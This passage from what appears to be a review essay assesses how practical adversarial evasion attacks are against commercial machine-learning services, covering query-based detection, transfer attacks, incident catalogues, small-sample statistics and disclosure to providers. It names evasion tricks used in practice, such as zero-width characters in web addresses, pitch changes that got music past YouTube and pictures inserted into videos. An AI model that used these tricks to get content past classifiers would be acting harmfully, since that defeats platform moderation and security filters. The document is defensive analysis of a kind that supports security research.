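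It is unclear how well these methods would work for video and speech, and the Blacklight paper leaves speech to future work. The methods could flag legitimate customers, who may have good reasons to submit several edits of one film. But V-BAD's targeted queries differ so little from one another that Blacklight's rounding would make most of them look identical, so they should be easy to catch.

Detection does not help against an attacker who sends no queries, or one who trains a surrogate on ordinary inputs. Wallace and colleagues collected translations for 4.5 million sentences from a public dataset, so their queries would not have looked like many versions of one sentence. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training, which they consider effective against transfer. That looks too hopeful now that Nie and colleagues have fooled ten commercial models with transferred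 images, although outsiders don't know how the companies trained those models.

### Whether real attackers use these methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that security teams give adversarial attacks a low priority because attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

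The researchers then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks that had been around for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so spammers get little feedback. An attack that works on a single model, which is what most papers test, may therefore fail against the whole system. Cloud services are more exposed in this respect because customers pay for a prompt answer to every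 query.

Their third example is a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who cares more about time than queries might prefer the third-placed team's method, but research papers rarely measure the attacker's working time.

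The same argument appears in research on network intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. But the paper takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and other researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. Also, unlike cloud services, intrusion detectors are not meant to answer outsiders' queries.

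The argument about gradients also covers fewer attacks than it first appears to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies that an attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping the best. Several attacks that worked on live services were even simpler. Hosseini and colleagues inserted pictures into videos and put dots into insults, random changes of pitch got some music clips past YouTube, and criminals hid zero-width characters in web addresses. The decades-old tricks on the phishing pages also still worked on a modern detector.

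Incident records can't settle how common such attacks are. A successful evasion often goes unreported, as when a copyrighted song stays online and nobody finds out why. Some records also include harmless events. MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains demonstrations by researchers as well as crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the catalogue's case studies and separates out academic tests done without malice, including some on production systems, where it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack in real life. The evasion cases it covers include a theft of government tax money and attacks on a spam filter. The paper favours measures outside the model, such as auditing the model's predictions and restricting what people use them for.

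ATLAS also lacked eight real-world attacks listed in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). One of them is Tek Fog, an app said to spread fake news and hijack social media trends in India, but that is a different problem from fooling a classifier with an altered input.

Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their presentation whether real attackers compute gradients, and end by admitting "We cannot prove it (yet)". For now, providers have more reason to worry about look-alike characters and other simple tricks than about a perturbation that takes 60,000 queries.

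### Why results age

Commercial models often change without notice. An update may stop a finished adversarial input from working, as happened to some of the Devil's Whisper recordings, but leave the method for making new ones intact. Another update may remove the weakness that the attack exploits. For example, if Google has stopped sampling the first frame of every second, the original insertion attack will fail however much extra work the attacker does.

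*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are especially impractical against models that keep changing. This argument is most convincing when the attacker relies on inputs prepared in advance. An attacker who can easily query the updated model can restart the attack against it.

Small samples make old results harder to interpret. If all n attempts in a test succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as

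0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 24 published tests of pictures inserted into videos, this gives 88%. For seven successful recordings out of seven, it gives 65%, and for a single image, such as the skiers labelled as a dog, only 5%. The formula assumes independent attempts on a random sample. The 24 tests used the same twelve pairings of three videos and four pictures at two insertion rates, so the real uncertainty is larger. If a later test had a lower success rate, it would be hard to tell whether the service had improved or the first sample had been lucky.

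Few researchers have repeated an attack on a live service. Duan and colleagues could check the YouTube attack two years later because they had the original code, but such code is often unavailable. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that code had been released for only half of them and that only three included any cost in dollars.

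Researchers have reported attacks privately to the companies, but customers still can't tell whether the weaknesses were fixed. The providers told the TextBugger researchers that they would fix the weaknesses in their next versions, while Google decided not to track the music attack as a security bug. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting weaknesses, and easier cooperation between companies and researchers. Checking an old result can be cheap. At 0.4 cents per query, resubmitting the 46 successful ALIF recordings would cost about 18 cents.
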